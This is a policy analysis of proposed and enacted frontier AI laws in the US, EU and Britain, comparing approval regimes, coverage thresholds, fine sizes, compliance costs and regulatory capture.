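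A law can let developers release a model unless the government steps in, or it can require them to get approval first. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer may release its model unless the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The MONITOR Act requires the developer to wait for approval. If officials are slow, the public could be exposed to a dangerous model under FRONTIER, while the delay would fall on developers under MONITOR.

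A licence protects careful developers better against rivals that cut their testing, but it also puts every developer in the same queue. A company that finished its tests months ago could wait behind one that had barely started. The regulator could fix this by accepting good test results from a developer's own evaluators, so that thorough applications move faster. Faster approval would partly make up for the time and money careful companies spend on safety.

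Either system could be abused for political ends, as Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests. The July bill's time limits and court review would help prevent this. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. That would protect developers from improvised orders like the one in June, unless officials gave a different reason for them.

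But an exclusive power with a high threshold can leave a government weaker than before. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft would let the government block a launch that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, the scale of catastrophe New York's law describes. Hashim said the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

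Even a well-drafted threshold of this size misses some harm. FRONTIER uses the same figures as Counsel Stack's copy of the California law, and it requires the total to come from a single incident. If a model's agents broke into 300 companies in separate attacks and did $5 million of damage to each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it was one incident or 300. The law could set a lower threshold for ordering a short delay than for banning a model for months.

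### Stricter conditions for releasing weights

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, and users can remove most of the safeguards by training the model further. Somebody will soon distribute an open model without its safeguards, so testers need to examine it in that form.

Under the July FRONTIER bill, releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A stricter law could require the developer to offer the model as a closed service for some months before releasing the weights. The developer could then see how people try to misuse the model while it is still possible to intervene.

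Such conditions protect what a careful company with closed models spends on safety, because its filter against weapons questions achieves much less if a user can get the same answer from an unfiltered open model. But the conditions could seriously burden a company that publishes weights. Open models have real benefits, since outside researchers can study them and small companies can build on them without depending on a supplier.

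Foreign competition is an even bigger difficulty. If an American developer must withhold its weights while a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, the law protects almost nobody from misuse, and the American company loses customers.

Legislators could apply the conditions only to models that are clearly more dangerous than any available open model. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average this year, so this rule might hold back a leading model's weights for only about that long. That delay would still give software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find. It would help much less against biological weapons, because there is no quick fix for them.

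### Liability to third parties

An AI agent might break into the booking system of a hospital that was never a customer of the agent's developer. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to use records held by the developer to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

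Liability favors careful companies because those that cause fewer accidents pay less. A regulator has to guess how much testing is enough, while a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to keep testing as long as it prevents more harm than it costs.

Negligence law can discourage a developer from looking for faults, because testing creates records that a victim's lawyer could use to prove the developer knew about a fault. If developers are liable whether or not they were careless, knowing about a fault does them less legal harm, and finding it early lets them prevent the damage.

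Critics reply that liability works badly for the worst disasters. A company with £10 billion that causes £40 billion of damage can pay for only a quarter of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Victims may also be unable to show which model an attacker used. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem, and insurers might demand better testing, but they have very few past losses on which to base their prices. Liability is therefore a good supplement for frequent, moderate harms, such as break-ins by stray agents, but it can't replace a power to stop a catastrophic release.

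### Limits on the pace of capability growth

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, Microsoft calls for an evidence-based conversation about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

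In principle, a legal limit on how fast companies may advance AI would help a careful developer more than any other duty, because the developer could spend more time on safety without falling behind its rivals. In Gan's race model, a rule on speed also reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than a rule on safety spending did.

The pace of AI development is difficult to measure. If regulators cap a benchmark score, a developer can skip the benchmark or train a model to do poorly on it. If they cap computing power, better algorithms will still produce better models from the same chips. A compulsory waiting period before a company can use a new model for AI research, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, is easier to define, but inspectors would still need to know what each company does with its unreleased models.

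Supporters of a limit must also explain what happens if China doesn't adopt it. A short waiting period probably wouldn't erase an American lead of several months, but a strict cap might. Legislators who aren't ready to set a limit could give the regulator the power to impose one for a fixed time. The regulator could spend the first year collecting the measurements it would need. Once AI does most of the research, legislators may have very little time to write this power into law.

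### A minimum set

For a law whose purpose is to stop careful developers from losing ground because of their safety work, five duties seem to be the minimum:

1. Developers give outside testers a minimum period of full access before release and before wide internal use.
2. Evaluators whom the developer doesn't choose verify the tests and the safeguards.
3. The government can delay or stop any model that lacks the safeguards its abilities require.
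4. Developers report serious incidents and near misses in confidence.
5. Staff and contractors can report breaches to the regulator without losing their jobs or contracts.

A careful developer might find that its new model can help design a biological weapon, and spend eight weeks fixing it, while its closest rival has an equally dangerous model. Without compulsory testing, the rival may never look for the problem. Without independent evaluators, it can look half-heartedly and report that it found nothing. If the government can't stop the release, the rival can admit the danger and launch anyway. Compulsory testing, independent evaluation and the power to stop a release are therefore each of limited use without the others. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers are less burdensome and help officials catch evasion, which matters most while the tests are still poor.

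California and New York have some of these duties in law, but not the first three. The EU comes closest to the full set, mainly because the Commission can evaluate and restrict models. Among the bills in Congress, SAFE AI comes closest. Britain could make testing and verification conditions of sale. It would have little control over how an American company uses a model internally in the United States, so it would need an agreement with the US government to cover that use.

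A published framework would help the public and later legislators understand what developers do, but would do little to equalise their costs unless a regulator set its minimum contents. Liability mainly compensates victims. Conditions on model weights mainly prevent irreversible misuse, although they also protect a closed developer's investment in safeguards. A government may have good reason to include all of these, provided it doesn't drop independent verification to get them passed.

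It is harder to decide whether limits on pace belong in the minimum set, because the answer depends on what the main danger is. Someone who thinks it is that companies skip tests can leave the limits as a reserve power. But a developer can satisfy all five duties and still move as fast as its evaluators can work, so anyone who thinks that even well-tested models are arriving too fast for anyone to control would put the limits in the minimum set.

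## Setting thresholds, penalties and costs

A law can contain all five of those duties and still leave a careful developer worse off. If the definition of a covered model leaves out the model of the developer's closest rival, only the careful developer has to wait for the testers. If the fine is smaller than the profit from skipping the tests, the rival can skip them, pay the fine and still make money. If compliance costs every company about the same, it takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies, some of which may be careful too. An adviser can check for all three problems before the law passes.

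### Who the law covers

| Law or bill | Which models | Which companies | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The legislature |
| New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Same | Same | The legislature |
| EU (rules on systemic risk) | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Any size | The Commission |
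| FRONTIER bill, July version | The most advanced models | Depends on spending on AI research and development | A federal official, who can raise the thresholds |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a government can measure. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to advise the legislature each year from January 2027 on whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result, though no single measure does well on all three criteria.

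### Computing power

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it starts. It also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded California's threshold.

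But a capable model can take relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Chinese developer Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 1% as much, to train Kimi K2.5, released six months later. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index (147 and 148), yet Grok 4 is far above California's threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below even the EU's. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall outside California's law.

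Kimi K2.5 was about five points behind the best models when it came out, so its exemption probably did little harm to the leading developers. An equally efficient model at the frontier would be a more serious problem, because its developer could skip tests that rivals had to run.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more computing power when the model answers questions. The last needs no extra training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power per answer usually lets a developer train with about 100 times less. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations to train might then need only 10²⁴. This would be too expensive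 for a popular chatbot, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers could afford it.

Careful drafting can close some of these gaps. California, for example, counts fine-tuning and other later training towards a model's computing total. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A start-up that modifies someone else's frontier model is therefore exempt. This is sensible for most start-ups, but it leaves nobody with a duty to test the modified version.

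New York dropped one safeguard of this kind. The New York State Senate's original text also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause.

A fixed compute threshold can miss an efficient model, and it also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, many of them presumably well behind the frontier. The EU already has this problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite requests from experts and governments.

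### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to check and is a fairly good indicator of which companies can afford a compliance department. Both state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't stay under a revenue threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and still avoid the heavier duties in California and New York. Both states also use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grows from $300 million to $3 billion in a year stays outside the heavier tier until the following January. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents, but the main fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

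The July FRONTIER bill would use research spending instead, according to Ripon Advance. This test would cover a rich company with no sales. It also fits how developers work, since Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research computing spending goes on work other than the final training run. But developers have some freedom in what they label as research, and the test would not cover an efficient developer like Moonshot if its research spending fell below the threshold.

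### Measured capability

Capability thresholds are closest to what legislators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. If Epoch AI's index were used to measure this, Kimi K2.5 would have qualified easily in January 2026, when it scored 148. The best model a year earlier, OpenAI's o1, had scored about 143.

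A developer can't be certain of a model's benchmark scores until it has trained the model, and the developer could game the benchmarks. A relative definition can also stop covering a model that is still dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so a year later, when better models have pushed it out of the definition.

The best approach is probably to combine the tests. A computing-power threshold lets developers know early that the law is likely to cover them, and a regulator can add models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The EU does roughly this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that the EU can designate smaller models directly. Revenue is a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a company must file than for deciding whether a dangerous model gets tested.

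### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money when

*p × F > G*,

where *p* is the chance that the developer is caught and fined, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what it gains by skipping the duty.

The table uses a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week. It assumes that the authorities catch the developer half the time and always impose the maximum penalty.

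| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million | 13 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | 39 minutes |
| New York before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | $15 million | 6.6 hours |
| EU | 3% of turnover, or $600 million | $300 million | 5.5 days |

The state fines are trivial for a company of this size. California could count several violations and fine the company for each, but it would take 385 fines to equal one week of the company's revenue. New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

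Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even the old fines would have been far too small to deter the invented developer, so the cut mattered less than it may appear.

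The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but the calculation overstates it. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the previous financial year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer's turnover was only $8 billion that year, the most it could owe is $240 million. The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce the fine. At a 10% discount rate, a $600 million fine due in three years is equivalent to about $450 million today.

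The 50% chance of detection may also be too high. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine falls to $120 million, or about two days' revenue. Independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers would raise that chance. This could change a developer's decision under the EU's rules, but under California's the fine would be only $1 million even if detection were certain.

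### What a lead is really worth

Weekly revenue is a rough stand-in for *G*. A developer that delays a new model still sells its old ones, and it would have to pay for the computers to run the new one. But it may lose customers for much longer than the delay.

Suppose the developer can save six weeks by skipping its tests. The new model would add 20% to its revenue, and half of that would be profit. The next table shows how often the EU would have to catch the developer for a $600 million fine to deter it.

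| What the developer counts as its gain | Gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue for six weeks | $2.3 billion | Impossible |
| Extra revenue from the new model | $462 million | 77% |
| Extra profit from the new model | $231 million | 39% |
| Extra profit, plus the profit (again half of revenue) on 5% of a year's sales that it would otherwise lose to rivals | $731 million | Impossible |

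The last two rows differ only in whether customers come back. An adviser judging whether a fine is large enough should therefore look for data on how quickly business customers switch models and whether they return.

Fines based on turnover also fall unequally on rivals. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, because its turnover includes advertising. Google might gain no more from a six-week lead than OpenAI would, but it would risk a far larger fine. A fine based on revenue from the model in question would match the gain more closely, although companies would argue about how much revenue that model produced.

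### Why stopping sales works differently

A regulator with the power to halt sales can take away the sales time a developer gains by skipping tests. A developer that skips six weeks of tests can start selling a new model six weeks earlier. If its chance of being caught is *p*, and the regulator then halts sales of the model for *h* weeks, it loses *p × h* weeks of sales on average. Skipping stops being worthwhile when *p × h* is above 6, so the halt has to last more than 12 weeks if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 30 weeks if it is 20%.

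When the penalty is a halt on sales, the value of a week's sales cancels out, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether a lead brings in $10 million a week or $1 billion. This is a big advantage over a fine, but it holds only if every week is worth about the same. The first weeks after a launch may be worth more, before rivals catch up, and a halt a year later would then deter much less.

A halt also hurts customers, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed, so a regulator may hesitate to order one, and developers may count on that. The regulator could start with a milder step, such as stopping sales to new customers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the EU's first choice, ahead of any restriction on sales. That is reasonable while both sides are learning, but if the talks drag on while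 an untested model stays on sale, the developer keeps what it gained by skipping the tests.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely, partly because analysts disagree about how much of the required work companies would do anyway. In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues studied the proposed AI Act for the European Commission by listing the tasks it required and pricing the hours of work. They estimated that a quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Some of Renda's team replied that the 17% overhead used to calculate this total applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already.

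Those figures concern high-risk uses such as hiring software, so they are of little use for estimating a frontier developer's costs. To use invented numbers again, such a developer might spend $25 million a year on fifty staff at $500,000 each and another $25 million on computing power for tests. That $50 million total would be 0.25% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, and more than 8% for one that brings in $600 million, just above the state thresholds. The larger company should worry more about delay than about these costs, since six weeks without the new model would cost it $231 million in profit.

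New York's bill also requires large developers to pay the whole cost of running the office that oversees them, in "pro rata shares", but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If every company pays the same, a developer that has just crossed the threshold will pay as much as Google. Basing the shares on revenue would avoid this.

Smaller frontier developers have much less to do. In California, those with revenue below $500 million must publish a short report with facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These developers are unlikely to be struggling start-ups, because 10²⁶ operations cost about $56 million at a rental price of $2 an hour for a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The actual cost is higher because chips rarely run at full speed.

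Anyone who receives a compliance cost estimate from a developer should ask how much of the required work the developer already does. If the estimate covers 50 staff and the developer already employs 40 of them to do that work, the law adds only ten.

### Do large developers want rules to keep rivals out?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a practice people now call regulatory capture. Critics of AI laws similarly argue that large developers ask for rules because they can easily pay for lawyers and testers, while new rivals can't.

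The costs above show that this could happen, since a fixed cost of $50 million is more than thirty times as heavy for the $600 million company as for the $20 billion one. Large companies also supply much of the expertise. Anthropic published a model transparency framework to inform legislators, and CSIS found that it was the only one of nine frameworks without security measures. People also move between policy work and AI companies. The report on California's law by Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others lists both an adviser who has since joined OpenAI and the co-author who went to Anthropic.

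In the United States, companies seem to have weakened AI rules more than they have used them against rivals. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers responded to opponents of SB 53 by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropping compulsory audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted the threshold to stay low. CSIS likewise finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those resembling industry practice passed. Illinois is a partial exception because its new law requires outside evaluations.

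Smaller companies and their governments lobby too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Such requests may be fair, but granting them can also exempt a careless smaller developer.

The usual reply to the capture charge is to limit the duties to the largest firms. California did this partly for that reason. According to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers first added a revenue test to avoid overburdening start-ups. This answers most of the charge, because a rule that applies only to the leaders can't do much to protect them from newcomers. But it leaves a gap in safety. The legislature admitted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

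One test of whether a clause favours incumbents is how much it would burden the company that supports it. If a large developer supports an audit duty that would delay its own releases, the accusation of regulatory capture is weak. The accusation is much stronger if the developer supports a licence it already qualifies for and opposes the audit.

### Supports for careful developers

A government can also lower the cost of being careful. Four kinds of help are often discussed, and each could benefit the wrong companies.

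A frontier law could presume, as EU product law does, that a company complies if it follows an official standard. This would give a developer some certainty before it spends money on testing. In California, meeting an approved federal standard can similarly count as compliance with incident-reporting rules. Christoph notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, the largest companies might write an easy standard, or a good standard might go out of date while still protecting everyone who follows it. The presumption should expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews it, and new evidence of danger should override it.

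Legal protection would let rivals cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. American law has offered a limited form since 1984. Companies that notify the government of joint research can be sued under antitrust law only for ordinary damages, not triple damages. Congress designed this protection for research, so it probably wouldn't cover an agreement to delay finished models. Broader protection could shelter a cartel, because companies allowed to agree on delays for safety could use them to keep prices high. To reduce that risk, a regulator could approve each delay in advance, set an end date and forbid any discussion of prices or customers.

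Shared testing facilities would help most with equipment that each company would use only occasionally, such as a secure laboratory for testing biological risks. A government can easily plan such a facility and never build it. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the state provides the money, and the cluster's stated purpose is research and innovation in general. A shared facility also has to keep each company's secrets from its rivals. If companies fear leaks, they will bring their old models and test the new ones in-house. And if the facility is short of staff, a careful developer could fall behind its competitors while it waits to test.

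Governments can also prefer careful developers when they buy AI, but the preference has to be worth a lot of money to change what frontier developers do. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about half a week's revenue for the invented developer. Public contracts would matter much more to a smaller company. But a government can use contracts to reward obedience as easily as safety, and the Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract limits. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a federal agency could in principle use a contract to override a state safety duty. Favouritism would be easier to spot if governments published their scoring criteria and had an outside evaluator supply the safety score.
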